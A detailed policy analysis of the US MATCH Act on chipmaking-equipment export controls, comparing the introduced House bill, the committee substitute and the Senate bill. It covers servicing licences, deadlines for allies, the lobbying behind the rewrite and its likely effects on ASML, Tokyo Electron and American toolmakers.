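One sentence in the substitute could make servicing licences much harder to get. It requires officials to certify in a yearly report to Congress that servicing at listed facilities requires a US or allied licence and that applications "are reviewed under the same standard", but it does not specify which standard.

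"The same standard" most naturally refers to the words "a presumption of denial", which end the previous item in the list, on exports. On this reading, officials could truthfully make the certification only if they presumed denial for servicing too.

The phrase could also mean that the United States and its allies must use the same standard as each other, whatever it is. That would suit a bill about aligning their controls, and it fits the rest of the substitute better. The instructions for talks with allies, the controls to impose if the talks fail and the definition of countrywide controls all apply a presumption of denial to exports but not to servicing. The version printed by the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April had a single certification covering both exports and servicing, under a policy of denial. If Baumgartner had wanted the same standard for both in the substitute, he could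 have changed "policy" to "presumption" in that sentence without splitting it.

The second reading is therefore somewhat more likely to be what the drafters meant, but an administration could defend either. Freifeld's report does not settle which is correct, because it mentions only that the policy of denial had been removed.

The clause governs a report and does not itself set licensing policy. The substitute provides no penalty if officials fail to certify. The first report is due 180 days after enactment, 60 days before the deadline for the US controls. In the introduced bill the controls came first, at 150 days, so the report's deadline is probably left over from the earlier timetable. The June House version repeats both the clause and the mismatch in deadlines.

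### Four cases under both texts

These cases assume that the Netherlands and Japan have not matched the US rules by the deadline, and that the United States has extended its own controls to their companies.

| Case | Introduced bill | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Older immersion DUV machine for a Hua Hong factory making mature chips | Prohibited | Licence, presumption of denial |
| Cryogenic etch tool for an unlisted Chinese factory | Licence, policy of denial | No new restriction on most models; presumption of denial for those in 3B001 |
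| Repair of an ASML machine in an advanced SMIC factory | Licence, policy of denial | Licence, standard unclear |
| Tool for an existing Korean-owned factory | Generally exempt | Exempt |

Suppose Hua Hong wants an ASML NXT:1980Di for a factory that makes only older chips. The bill as introduced would have listed the factory because Hua Hong owns it, so ASML could not have sold it the machine. The substitute does not list the factory, but the machine is still chokepoint equipment. ASML would need a Dutch licence and also a US one, which would be subject to a presumption of denial.

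ASML could argue that the factory serves only civilian customers. Officials might reply that the same is true of most mature-chip factories, and that Congress chose a countrywide control knowing this. They could also reasonably worry that Hua Hong might move the machine to its 7 nm site in Shanghai, although the move could need a licence too. Refusal seems more likely than approval. The change would matter more for immersion machines the factory already has, because ASML could get permission to keep them running.

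Cryogenic etch tools are the clearest case of a restriction being removed. The introduced bill would have required officials to refuse any sale of these tools to a Chinese-owned factory. The substitute would let Tokyo Electron sell most models to an unlisted factory subject only to Japanese law, though a model that met the description in 3B001 would still face a presumption of denial.

Existing controls on cryogenic etch tools apply only to advanced factories. Tom's Hardware called the removal of the bill's restriction on these tools "somewhat cosmetic" because, it said, existing controls already kept them from Chinese chipmakers. That is wrong for a buyer whose factory isn't advanced, though few such factories have much use for the tools.

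The servicing and export rules could lead to different outcomes for repairs at an advanced SMIC factory. The introduced bill would have required officials to refuse ASML's application. Under the substitute, they could approve it, or presume denial if they took the stricter view of the "same standard" clause. But a licence to repair a machine would not clearly allow ASML to ship the parts. A new laser or lens component is an item going to a listed facility, and both texts prohibit such exports when the ally has not matched the US controls. ASML might therefore be free to recalibrate the machine or update its software, but not to replace broken parts.

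ChinaTalk finds the bill too vague to tell whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep delivering lasers, and expects an administration to enforce no more than the minimum. For listed facilities, the text is clearer than ChinaTalk suggests, at least on lasers shipped from abroad. It is less clear whether the prohibition covers parts that ASML already keeps in a Chinese warehouse, because it mentions exports and re-exports but not transfers within China. Officials could still restrict those parts under the separate requirement for "comprehensive" controls on listed facilities, and the yearly certification does cover such transfers.

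Both the introduced bill and the substitute exempt Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an as an existing foreign-owned factory, so a Japanese toolmaker could keep supplying it. American tools would still need the yearly US approvals Samsung already relies on. The introduced bill's clause on research partners could still have blocked sales to the plant, but the substitute drops that clause.

Servicing at the plant is less certain, because in both texts the exemption from the countrywide controls covers only "exports". Read literally, the introduced bill would have let ASML sell Samsung a new immersion machine for Xi'an but required officials to refuse permission to install it. The drafters are very unlikely to have wanted that, and a regulator would probably extend the exemption to servicing. Under the substitute, even on a literal reading, ASML would only need a licence to install the machine.

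## What changed for the Netherlands, Japan and other allies?

The substitute gives allied governments 240 days after enactment to match the US controls, up from 150 in the introduced bill. If they miss the deadline, the United States must still extend its own controls to their companies, and the substitute lists more ways to do so. A new clause on unilateral controls mainly protects American toolmakers.

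### How much longer would the allies have?

Both texts count their deadlines from the day the bill becomes law.

| Step | Introduced bill | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Review of chokepoint equipment and listed facilities | Day 60 | Day 90 |
| Account to Congress of the talks with allies | Briefing, day 90 | Written report, day 120 |
| US rules on American equipment and listed facilities | Day 150 | Day 240 |
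| Deadline for allies | Day 150 | Day 240 |
| Single extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Latest possible deadline for allies | Day 240 | Day 300 |
| First yearly report to Congress | Day 180 | Day 180 |
| Expiry of the Act | 5 years | 5 years |

The substitute's ordinary deadline is the same as the latest one possible under the introduced bill. Congress might not pass the bill until 2027, according to *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+. If the president signed it on 1 January 2027, the allies would have until 29 August, or 28 October with the extension.

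The 2023 export controls suggest how long an ally needs to put new rules into effect. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached their agreement in late January of that year. Japan's rules took effect on 23 July and the Dutch rules on 1 September, roughly 180 and 220 days later. Counted from the agreement, both countries would have missed a 150-day deadline but met a 240-day one, the Netherlands by only about three weeks. The MATCH Act's deadline also has to cover the negotiations, so 240 days looks feasible for a willing government but tight for a reluctant one.

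The substitute would also give the allies longer to respond to the official list of tools and factories. It leaves 150 days between the review and their deadline, up from 90 in the introduced bill. The allies would know the minimum list of equipment from the start, but officials could add to it in the review.

The extra time also helps Chinese buyers. ASML sold about 90 immersion DUV machines to China in 2024. At that rate, it could sell about 22 more in another 90 days, if it could deliver them and the Dutch government approved the sales that need a licence.

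### When could officials extend the deadline?

Both texts allow one extension. Officials must certify that it serves national security despite the risk of stockpiling, and that at least one ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards controls at least as strict as the American ones. They must also tell Congress what they have done to prevent stockpiling in the meantime. Under the substitute, the Commerce Secretary can grant the extension only with the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy secretaries.

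The substitute adds a condition that could make the extension hard to use. The Commerce Secretary may not grant an extension that lets an ally's controls fall short of the "same practical effect" as American ones, or that harms American companies' technological lead over allied companies. Taken literally, this would rule out almost any extension, because an ally that needs more time has not yet matched the American controls. The drafters more likely wanted to keep a short delay from becoming a lasting exemption.

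The substitute also limits the extension to the allies' deadline, whereas the introduced bill applied it to the deadline for controls on American equipment as well. American toolmakers could therefore face new controls from day 240, while their Japanese competitors had until day 300.

Even then, US controls might not reach ASML or Tokyo Electron on the day the deadline passed. The Commerce Department would have to extend the controls to them, and neither text sets a date for it to finish. It could prepare the rules in advance or take several more months.

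### Did the committee restore the 150-day deadline?

Many later reports still put the allies' deadline at 150 days, including a ChinaTalk analysis written after the committee vote and *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news article of 5 December. These reports could be right about the House bill if Baumgartner's last amendment, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee adopted by voice vote on 22 April, restored the shorter deadline. The committee's record of the meeting does not show whether it did.

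The best evidence that the committee did not restore the 150 days in April is the version of the bill that Baumgartner drafted in June as an addition to the annual defence bill. That text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, gives allies 240 days and allows one extension of 60. It also repeats the 90-day review and the 120-day report. If the committee had restored the 150 days, Baumgartner would have had to reverse his own amendment within eight weeks and return to exactly the same timetable. That is unlikely but possible, since he did soften the bill in other ways in June, for instance by requiring officials to consult allies during the review.

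The 150-day figure has simpler explanations. FDD Action used it on 21 April, a day after the date on the substitute and a day before the committee amended it, so FDD Action cannot have taken the figure from the amendment. McCaul may have relied on the same older material for his speech. ChinaTalk treats the House and Senate bills as identical in substance, and 葉 links to the Senate bill, so either may have taken the figure from the Senate bill. The committee text therefore probably kept the 240 days, although only the wording of the amendment could confirm this.

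### What happens if an ally misses the deadline?

By day 240, officials must either certify to Congress that every allied supplier country has matched the US controls or list the countries that have not. The Commerce Department must then apply US controls to chokepoint equipment from those countries and prohibit exports from them to listed facilities.

The bill could also affect countries other than the Netherlands and Japan, because chokepoint equipment can include components. The German company Zeiss makes the lenses for ASML's machines. If officials classified these lenses as chokepoint equipment, Germany would have to adopt controls too. The substitute makes this more likely by naming optics among the components for officials to review.

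An ally that acts in time generally avoids the extended controls, even if another ally doesn't act. The servicing clause is an exception because it isn't limited to the listed countries. If Japan complied but the Netherlands did not, Tokyo Electron could still need a US licence to service its machines at listed facilities.

The most direct method is to treat a foreign machine as subject to US rules. Both texts allow this if the machine is the direct product of American technology or software, contains any controlled American content, or contains a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. The usual 25 percent threshold for American content would not apply, so one controlled part would be enough, even in a machine worth tens of millions of dollars. An ordinary American screw would not usually count, because "controlled" content means parts that would need their own licence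 for the destination.

The provision on chips is even broader. It presumes that a chip was made with American technology unless the toolmaker shows otherwise. Very few modern chipmaking machines would fall outside it. The Dutch government considers such claims an unacceptable overreach, according to 葉.

The Commerce Department could instead restrict what foreign manufacturers do with components already under US jurisdiction. For example, it could allow Cymer to send light sources to ASML only if ASML did not put them in machines for restricted Chinese buyers. This would be easier to justify legally than regulating a Dutch product, because the light sources are American. But it would work only while ASML needs Cymer's light sources. ASML might eventually be able to replace them with those from Gigaphoton in Japan, which also makes light sources for DUV machines, though redesigning and testing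 the machines would take time.

The introduced bill included both methods. The text the U.S. House of Representatives posted for the committee meeting keeps them and adds several others.

The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in December 2024 already extends US jurisdiction to many foreign-made chipmaking tools but exempts countries such as Japan and the Netherlands. The Commerce Department could end a country's exemption and require licences for the tools the rule covers. It would also have to write a new rule to restrict immersion DUV machines with an overlay above 2.40 nm, because these had no specific licence requirement.

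General Prohibition 10 forbids knowingly selling, buying, financing, transporting or servicing an item involved in an export violation. Section 764.2 lists other violations, including helping someone else break the rules. "Clarifying" these provisions would mean publishing guidance on how they apply to chipmaking tools. The Bureau published similar guidance in May 2025, warning that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could breach General Prohibition 10 because Huawei had probably obtained them in violation of US rules.

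Such guidance does little by itself, because General Prohibition 10 applies only when there is another violation. But if ASML shipped a machine without a required US licence, the bank that financed the sale and the company that transported the machine could also be liable if they knew about the violation. This could make it hard for ASML to defy the United States, even with the Dutch government's support.

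Under the substitute, "is informed" warning letters would go to the heads of companies that make chokepoint equipment and components in countries of concern and in every allied supplier country, including those that had matched the controls. The letters, which the substitute calls "compliance assistance", would explain regulations that the Commerce Department was issuing anyway. They would mainly make it hard for an executive to claim ignorance later, which matters because some violations depend on what a person knew.

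Civil fines for violations can reach twice the value of the transaction. An immersion DUV machine costs tens of millions of dollars, so one illegal sale could lead to a very large fine. FDD Action supported a separate bill, which the committee approved on the same day, to raise the limit to four times the transaction's value. ChinaTalk notes that the United States could also seize a company's assets or cut it off from American technology.

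The Commerce Department could already use all of these methods without the MATCH Act. The substitute's longer list mainly gives it more choice, and the text also permits "other methods". As in the introduced bill, the department must produce the required restrictions, whichever method it uses.

It is less certain that an administration would enforce them against an ally. ChinaTalk notes that in 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months.

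ChinaTalk also identifies important differences from that case. European leaders considered the pipeline vital to their energy security, while restrictions on chipmaking tools mainly threaten the income of particular companies. The United States has also been negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan about these tools for years, and both countries already tolerate some American action against smuggling through other countries. Allied governments therefore seem less likely than in 1982 to openly order companies to disobey US rules. They could still resist more quietly, for instance by challenging the controls diplomatically or by adopting weaker ones and arguing that they were equivalent.

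### Whom does the rule on unilateral controls protect?

The substitute adds a one-sentence "rule of construction", a clause on how to interpret the rest of the Act. Under this rule, nothing in the Act directs officials to "enact unilateral controls or licensing policies" when an ally's controls do not have the same practical effect as American ones.

The wording probably doesn't protect allies from American pressure. The United States extends its controls to foreign companies when an ally has failed to match them. If the rule prevented that, it would cancel the bill's main threat, and courts and agencies usually avoid interpretations that make another provision pointless.

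The rule makes more sense as protection for American toolmakers, which can lose sales to foreign rivals when only the United States restricts a tool.

This protection is hard to reconcile with another part of the substitute, which requires the Commerce Secretary to publish controls on American equipment by day 240 whether or not the allies have acted. The two provisions are compatible if the department extends equivalent controls to foreign companies at the same time. Lam and Tokyo Electron would then face similar restrictions, so the controls would no longer be unilateral in effect.

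The foreign controls could come later if the allies had an extension or the department had not finished its rules. An administration could then cite the rule of construction as a reason to delay the controls on American companies. It could even argue that one uncooperative ally was enough, because the rule applies when "any" allied supplier country's controls fall short.

Supporters of prompt controls could point to the rule's wording. It refers to "covered agency heads", a group led by the Commerce Department's under secretary for export controls and the Secretary of State, but the Commerce Secretary is the one who must publish regulations by day 240. The rule may therefore not limit that duty. The mismatch is probably an oversight, because the introduced bill required the agency heads to publish the regulations. The June version repeats it.

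The better reading is that the deadline still applies and the department should issue both sets of controls together. But an administration that preferred to wait could plausibly argue otherwise, and the bill's limits on court review would make the delay hard to challenge.

The rule also does not stop the Commerce Department from imposing unilateral controls under its existing powers, as the department did in October 2022.

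### What would count as compliance?

Both texts allow an ally to use "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect" instead of copying American law. The Netherlands, for example, could keep its case-by-case system if it refused roughly the same sales that the United States would refuse.

US officials would decide whether the effect was the same, and an administration that wanted to avoid a dispute could accept fairly weak controls. The June version lets officials submit their certification to Congress confidentially, so the public would have trouble checking their decision.

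The April wording of the test also contains a drafting mistake. To pass, an ally must require licences for "all applicable items", not only those going to listed facilities. Read literally, this means the ally would have to restrict almost any product that American rules could reach, wherever it was going. The text that the U.S. House of Representatives printed on 2 April has the same mistake, and the June version adds the missing limit.

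Companies could help officials judge an ally's controls. Unlike the introduced bill, the substitute requires a confidential channel for information from the public and industry. The channel covers the talks and the extended controls as well as the review of equipment, so Lam could report that a Japanese competitor was still supplying a listed facility. Foreign companies could use it too, since the text does not limit it to Americans. But a company may never see what a competitor has told the government about it, and the substitute does not guarantee a chance to reply.

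### How could officials lift the controls or bring them back?

If an ally matches the US controls after the deadline, officials "may" end or modify the extended controls on goods from that country, but they don't have to. The introduced bill only required officials to notify Congress. The substitute also requires them to provide their evidence and explain how they will monitor the ally.

If officials find that the ally has since suspended or materially weakened its controls, they must notify Congress and restore the American controls within 60 days of that finding. The substitute makes clear that weak licensing counts. If the Netherlands adopted a presumption of denial, got the US controls lifted, and then began approving most sales of immersion DUV machines to China, officials could find that it had weakened its control even though Dutch law had not changed. Neither text sets a deadline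 for the finding, so an administration could delay by leaving the matter under review.

In both texts, the duty to restore controls applies only after officials have lifted or modified earlier ones. An ally that complied by the original deadline would never have faced extended controls, so this clause would not require the United States to respond if that ally later stopped complying. The Commerce Department could still act under its other powers.

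In both texts, the Act expires five years after enactment. Because the deadline for allies is later in the substitute, the duty to restrict their companies would last a little over four years at most. Expiry would not cancel legal proceedings or obligations that had already begun, so a company could still face punishment for an earlier violation. The Commerce Department could probably keep the regulations in force under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but the MATCH Act would no longer require it to.

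## Why was the bill scaled back?

The most likely reason is pressure from American toolmakers. The tools Baumgartner dropped are mostly ones that American companies sell, while the main one he kept comes from ASML. This is an inference from comparing the two texts. Baumgartner does not explain the cuts in the statement the House Foreign Affairs Committee published after the vote, and the lobbying disclosures from that spring do not link any company's request to a particular deletion.

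### Who was lobbying?

On 16 April, Freifeld reported that the introduced bill had upset the industry "both in the U.S. and abroad". An expert she did not name called it a "runaway train". The bill would have forced allies to match US controls, but it also added new restrictions on whole countries and companies. Freifeld did not report who persuaded Baumgartner to change the bill, or whether anyone did.

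Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026), a copy of the same story on another website, has a summary line that attributes the cuts to "pushback from allies and US tech companies". This claim doesn't appear in the article itself. Tom's Hardware wrote that lawmakers had narrowed the bill "after industry pushback", but it relied on Freifeld's report, so it doesn't independently confirm the claim.

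Lobbying disclosures are closer to first-hand evidence. US law requires lobbyists to file quarterly reports listing the subjects they worked on and the parts of the government they contacted. They don't have to reveal what they asked for, when they asked, or how much they spent on each bill.

Applied Materials spent $760,000 on lobbying across all subjects in the first three months of 2026. The subjects it listed included "export control policy (Match Act)", according to Quiver Quantitative (2026), a website that tracks lobbying disclosures. The company was therefore lobbying on the bill before Baumgartner introduced it on 2 April.

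SEMI (2026), a trade association for suppliers of chipmaking equipment and materials, reported spending $470,000 on lobbying from April to June and listed all of H.R. 8170 among its subjects. Its trade lobbying also covered ten other bills and included contacts with both houses of Congress, the Commerce Department and the National Security Council. Among the lobbyists were a former official of the Bureau of Industry and Security and a former staff director of the House subcommittee that oversees export controls. They would have known whom to approach about the details of the bill, but only the first three weeks of that quarter came before the committee vote.

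The law firm Akin Gump (2026) reported $130,000 in fees for the same quarter from the Coalition of Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturers for work on US export control policy. The firm named neither the MATCH Act nor the coalition's members, so its report is weak evidence about this bill.

The best-documented lobbying supported the bill. Micron, the largest American memory chipmaker, was a driving force behind it and talked to lawmakers throughout the drafting, according to Freifeld's sources in *Micron pushes US Congress to crack down on chip tool sales*. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, spoke behind closed doors with members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee about a month before the vote. Micron competes with the Chinese chipmakers CXMT and YMTC, and argued that without more US action China could come to dominate memory chips as it dominates solar energy.

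One of Freifeld's sources said that Tokyo Electron, Lam, Applied Materials and KLA were also lobbying on the bill, but did not say what they were asking for.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in April. Lutnick raised a suspicion that one of ASML's EUV machines had reached China, according to Hawkins and Leonard in *US tells ASML it's concerned China may have top chip tool*. Fouquet and Lutnick also discussed ASML's investments in the United States. Afterwards, ASML circulated a document in Washington arguing that China had none of its EUV machines. The company may also have raised the MATCH Act, but the meeting alone is not evidence that it did.

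### What did the allied governments do?

In May, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, wrote that the Netherlands had complained about the bill to members of Congress and to the US government, above all about its reach over foreign companies. He was replying to written questions from a member of the Dutch parliament (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel*). He gave no dates for the contacts with Congress, but wrote that he, the prime minister and the foreign minister had raised the bill's economic effects during the Dutch king and queen's visit to the United States.

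That visit came before the rewrite became public. The royal couple and Prime Minister Rob Jetten had dinner with President Trump at the White House on 13 April, TrendForce reported, citing the news site NL Times. Jetten said it was important for the United States to hear the Dutch government's view, not only ASML's.

The substitute's metadata include the date 14 April, and Freifeld had seen a draft by the 16th. The timing is suggestive, but it leaves very little time for the message to get from the White House to Baumgartner and for him to act on it. The substitute added provisions as well as removing them, so work on it probably began before the dinner. If Dutch objections influenced the draft, they more likely came through quieter contacts earlier in the month.

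The Dutch were cautious in public at first. In early April the foreign ministry said it did not comment on foreign lawmakers' draft laws, according to NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools*. In June Sjoerdsma went to Washington to put his concerns to Congress, a trip he called "exceptional", according to The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026). His description suggests that no Dutch minister had appealed so directly to Congress in April, although diplomats may have.

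There is less evidence about Japan. Tom's Hardware reported that both governments had declined to comment publicly on the bill. Tokyo may have objected privately, but the only documented sign of Japanese lobbying before the vote is one source's mention of Tokyo Electron.

### How much did the toolmakers earn in China?

All five big toolmakers had a lot to lose. The table gives their latest full-year figures as of April 2026, though their financial years end in different months.

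| Company | Financial year | China's share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | To October 2025 | About 30%, or $8.5 billion |
| Lam Research | To June 2025 | About 34%, or $6.2 billion |
| KLA | To June 2025 | About 33%, or $4 billion |
| Tokyo Electron | To March 2025 | About 42%, or ¥1 trillion |
| ASML | 2025 | 33% |

The three American companies' totals add up to roughly the $19 billion that Tom's Hardware gives for 2025. Tom's Hardware also reports that their direct equipment shipments from the United States to China fell 34 percent that year. American toolmakers have factories in other countries too, so direct shipments understate how much they sell to China.

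China's share of ASML's sales was already falling. The company expected China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026. In the first quarter, China accounted for 19 percent of its machine sales, down from 36 percent in the previous quarter. Some of those sales were of dry lithography machines, which neither version of the bill put on its minimum list of restricted equipment. ASML sold most of its dry machines to China in 2023 and 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. The 33 percent figure therefore overstates how much ASML would lose from the countrywide control on immersion machines, although restrictions on listed facilities and servicing could cost it more.

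### What did the American toolmakers want?

Lam, KLA and Applied Materials had reasons to both support and fear the bill. They had complained that US rules put them at a disadvantage because their Dutch and Japanese competitors could still service machines that the US companies could not. A law that held everyone to the same rules would help them. Maggie Goodlander, a Democratic cosponsor, promised a "level playing field" when Rep. Michael Baumgartner's office announced the bill.

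But the introduced bill also restricted tools, such as Lam's cryogenic etchers, Applied Materials' cobalt tools and KLA's inspection equipment, that American companies could still sell to many Chinese factories. Under equal treatment, the American companies and their foreign rivals would have lost the same customers for these products.

The rewrite fits this mixed position well. Baumgartner dropped the named American products and most of 3B993, but kept the threat to impose US controls on foreign companies. He also added a clause against unilateral controls, which mainly protects American toolmakers. The cuts also correspond closely to the "runaway train" complaint, because they mostly removed restrictions that went beyond matching the allies' rules to America's.

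The table shows who gained from the main changes, compared with the introduced bill.

| Provision in the substitute | American toolmakers | Tokyo Electron | ASML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named etch, via and cobalt tools dropped | Gain | Gain | Little direct effect |
| Hua Hong and Huawei no longer named | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Servicing licences possible | Mixed | Gain | Gain |
| More time for allies | Mixed | Gain | Gain |
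| Clause against unilateral controls | Gain | Little effect | Little effect |
| Immersion DUV machines still restricted | Little direct effect | Little direct effect | No relief |

The servicing change is the hardest to explain by American pressure alone. US companies cannot service advanced Chinese factories, so they stood to benefit if the bill stopped ASML and Tokyo Electron from doing so. But under the bill as introduced, American companies would also have lost service work on their own chokepoint equipment in older factories, so they had something to gain from a softer rule, though less than foreign companies did.

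American toolmakers didn't get everything they might have wanted either. They probably wouldn't have chosen the substitute's stricter treatment of 3B001 and 3B002.

Micron's lobbying may help explain why some Chinese companies stayed in the bill and others did not. The substitute still covers Micron's competitors CXMT and YMTC, but no longer names Hua Hong, which is mainly a contract chipmaker. However, Baumgartner took the names of the three remaining companies from the 2022 purchasing law, so he may simply have wanted a list Congress had already approved.

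### Why allied pressure is not enough

Dutch objections probably did not drive the rewrite. Baumgartner kept the restriction on immersion DUV machines even though the Dutch had complained at the highest level. That restriction mattered more to the Netherlands than any of those he dropped.

The Dutch government's main legal objection was to American control over foreign companies, which the substitute kept. Sjoerdsma wrote that each country should be responsible for its own export law. The substitute would still override Dutch law if the Netherlands did not act, and it lists more ways to do so than the introduced bill did.

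Tokyo Electron did better than ASML, although the Dutch government's lobbying is far better documented than Japan's. The difference probably has to do with what the companies sell. Tokyo Electron makes etching and deposition tools, so American companies benefited from the same deletions. No American company makes immersion machines, so ASML had no US competitor pressing Congress for the same relief. (Lam and Applied Materials might still lose some sales if a Chinese company could not get lithography machines for a new factory, because it would not need their tools either.)

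Allied objections could more easily explain the longer deadline and the softer rule on servicing. Both changes benefited ASML and Tokyo Electron and made the demands on their governments easier to meet. But the Dutch government may have considered the servicing concession small. Sjoerdsma told parliament in May that servicing applications would still face a presumption of denial. He discussed the House and Senate bills together, so he may have been taking the stricter reading of the House text or describing the Senate bill.

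The bill's backers also had a reason to keep the restriction on older immersion machines. ASML reportedly planned to begin shipping the NXT:1965i, a revived older model, to China by the end of the year. On 20 April, the date of the substitute, Moolenaar wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio about the machine. He called the planned shipments a loophole and wanted the NXT:1965i treated "no more permissively" than the more capable NXT:1980i, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026).

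Moolenaar wanted the Bureau of Industry and Security to remove the upper overlay limit in 3B993.f.1.b.2 if the Dutch refused to act. The substitute sets aside the overlay condition in the same subparagraph. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, since Moolenaar was one of the bill's original cosponsors. ASML says it has always adjusted its business to comply with new export controls.

### Was Baumgartner trying to win votes?

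On 9 February, two months before the bill, Mast and Meeks, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, set out their priorities in a letter to Rubio and Lutnick. Six other members, including Baumgartner, joined them. The group called Dutch lithography equipment "the most important chokepoint in the supply chain" and asked for countrywide controls, with clear deadlines for the allies (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Chairman Mast Lead Letter Pledging Bipartisan*, 2026).

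The substitute is closer to this letter than the introduced bill is. The phrase "key chokepoint semiconductor manufacturing equipment" appears in both the letter and the text that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) posted for the committee meeting, while the introduced bill used "covered" instead of "key chokepoint". The letter also mentions electrostatic chucks, one of the components that officials would have to review under the substitute. It does not mention cryogenic etchers, cobalt tools or through-silicon vias, and it contains no request for a policy of denial.

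These similarities suggest that the committee's leaders or their staff influenced the rewrite. A committee chair largely decides which bills come up for a vote, so Baumgartner needed Mast's cooperation to advance his bill. Five of the letter's eight signatories, including Mast and Meeks, were not original cosponsors of the bill. They might have had reservations about its scope, or they might have stayed off for unrelated reasons.

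The letter does not show that its signatories opposed the broader version. Baumgartner signed the letter and then introduced that version, which two other signatories, Moolenaar and Huizenga, cosponsored. The letter's definition of chokepoint equipment, "all equipment and subcomponents that China cannot produce indigenously", is also broad enough to cover some of the tools he later dropped.

The vote of 36 to 8 provides little evidence either way. The bill would still have passed if thirteen supporters had switched sides. Baumgartner may have wanted a large bipartisan majority because it could help the bill later, including as an addition to the annual defence bill.

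This explanation is also compatible with company pressure. A member worried about Lam's sales could have asked for cryogenic etching to be removed from the bill, and Baumgartner would then have been responding to both a colleague and a company. The leaders had made their strongest case for the restriction on immersion machines, so keeping it while narrowing the rest of the bill would have been an obvious compromise.

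### Did the Trump administration want a weaker bill?

The administration had reasons to want a narrower bill. Freifeld reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security had held off new restrictions while the United States and China negotiated over trade. Bloomberg Law mentioned White House concerns about further limits on chip tools in its coverage of the vote. But the administration had no formal position on the bill in April and still had none in mid-June, according to Hawkins and Leonard.

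Some changes would make the bill easier to reconcile with diplomacy. A presumption of denial leaves officials room to approve sales, and the substitute drops the public accusations against 15 named Chinese companies. Other changes, such as the earlier cut-off date for the contents of 3B001 and 3B002, give the administration less freedom.

The administration's earlier proposals don't match the rewrite well either. Hawkins and Leonard report that Trump officials first threatened to cut ASML off from China completely, then offered the Netherlands and Japan much narrower measures, mainly on maintenance. If officials had shaped the substitute around those proposals, it would probably have kept strict servicing rules and dropped the new countrywide restriction on immersion machines, but Baumgartner kept the restriction and dropped the strict servicing rules.

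The administration might even have seen a tough bill as useful in bargaining, as long as it did not have to defend the bill as its own policy. ChinaTalk argues that negotiators could tell Beijing that Congress had limited what they could offer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had made this point about a different law on China, saying it was useful to be able to "refer things to the Hill".

Officials may also have given technical advice. US agencies often comment on draft bills without endorsing them, usually in private. The substitute cites individual parameters on the Commerce Control List, so someone with detailed knowledge of export rules probably helped write it. That person could have been a Commerce Department official, a committee lawyer or an industry lobbyist. Some changes look like ordinary legal fixes, such as removing the language on past ownership of factories.

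### Did the cuts go too far?

Members who wanted strict controls had grounds for thinking it was a mistake to let unlisted factories keep buying cryogenic etchers and to stop naming Hua Hong, which makes mostly older chips. In their February letter, the committee leaders argued that the United States could not reliably check what happened to a tool once it was in China. American inspectors need Chinese permission for a visit, may wait weeks or months for it, and then work under escort by Chinese security personnel. The leaders also wanted to restrict tools for older chips because those chips go into Chinese weapons.

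Still, the bill's best-known supporters did not make this complaint in their statements around the vote. Moolenaar welcomed the result. FDD Action had emphasised the deadline for allies and the extension of US controls if they missed it. The substitute kept both, although it gave the allies more time. Supporters who cared mainly about closing the gap between US and allied controls had little reason to oppose the substitute.

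Others thought Baumgartner had given up very little. Tom's Hardware called the change on cryogenic etching "somewhat cosmetic" and considered the original countrywide ban excessive because the bill separately restricted the companies most likely to misuse the tools. But a countrywide ban would also have covered factories that Washington had not yet identified.

The Dutch government considered the cuts too small because they did not address its main objections. In his May reply to parliament, three weeks after the committee vote, Sjoerdsma said the government would keep raising its concerns "at all levels".

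## Did the changes last, and did they satisfy the bill's opponents?

The April concessions lasted in the House at least until June, when Baumgartner drafted an amendment to add the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. The Senate bill never contained them. In July senators were preparing to put the MATCH Act into their own defence bill, reportedly in a stronger form than the House committee had approved. The Act was still not law in early December. The concessions did little to satisfy critics abroad, whose main complaint is that the United States would regulate foreign companies.

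### What is in the Senate bill?

The published text of the Senate bill, S. 4281, is dated 13 April, a week before the substitute, so Pete Ricketts and his cosponsors did not write it in response to the House concessions. Their bill was close to the one Baumgartner had introduced, which he then scaled back.

| Subject | House substitute, 20 April | Senate bill, 13 April |
|---|---|---|
| Cryogenic etch, via and cobalt tools | Not named | All restricted countrywide |
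| Huawei and Hua Hong | Not named | All their facilities listed |
| Exports of chokepoint equipment | Presumption of denial | Policy of denial |
| Servicing | Licence, standard unclear | Licence, policy of denial |
| Deadline for allies | Day 240, or 300 if extended | Day 150, or 240 if extended |
| Expiry | After five years | None |

The Senate bill treats equipment much as the House bill did when introduced. Officials could exempt items in classification number 3B993, but not cryogenic etchers. The Senate bill also sets a figure for the general test of what China can make. A country of concern makes a tool "in sufficient volumes" only if its output could meet 75 percent of current demand from all countries of concern. If those countries needed 200 machines of one type a year, China would have to be able to make 150 that were good enough for advanced chipmakers elsewhere.

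The Senate bill covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC by citing section 5949, the purchasing law that the substitute also uses. Baumgartner may have taken the citation from the Senate bill. But the senators also named Hua Hong and Huawei, and they did not limit the clause to facilities or companies already under US restrictions. A Hua Hong factory making only older chips would therefore be a listed facility, as would a CXMT factory making only older memory.

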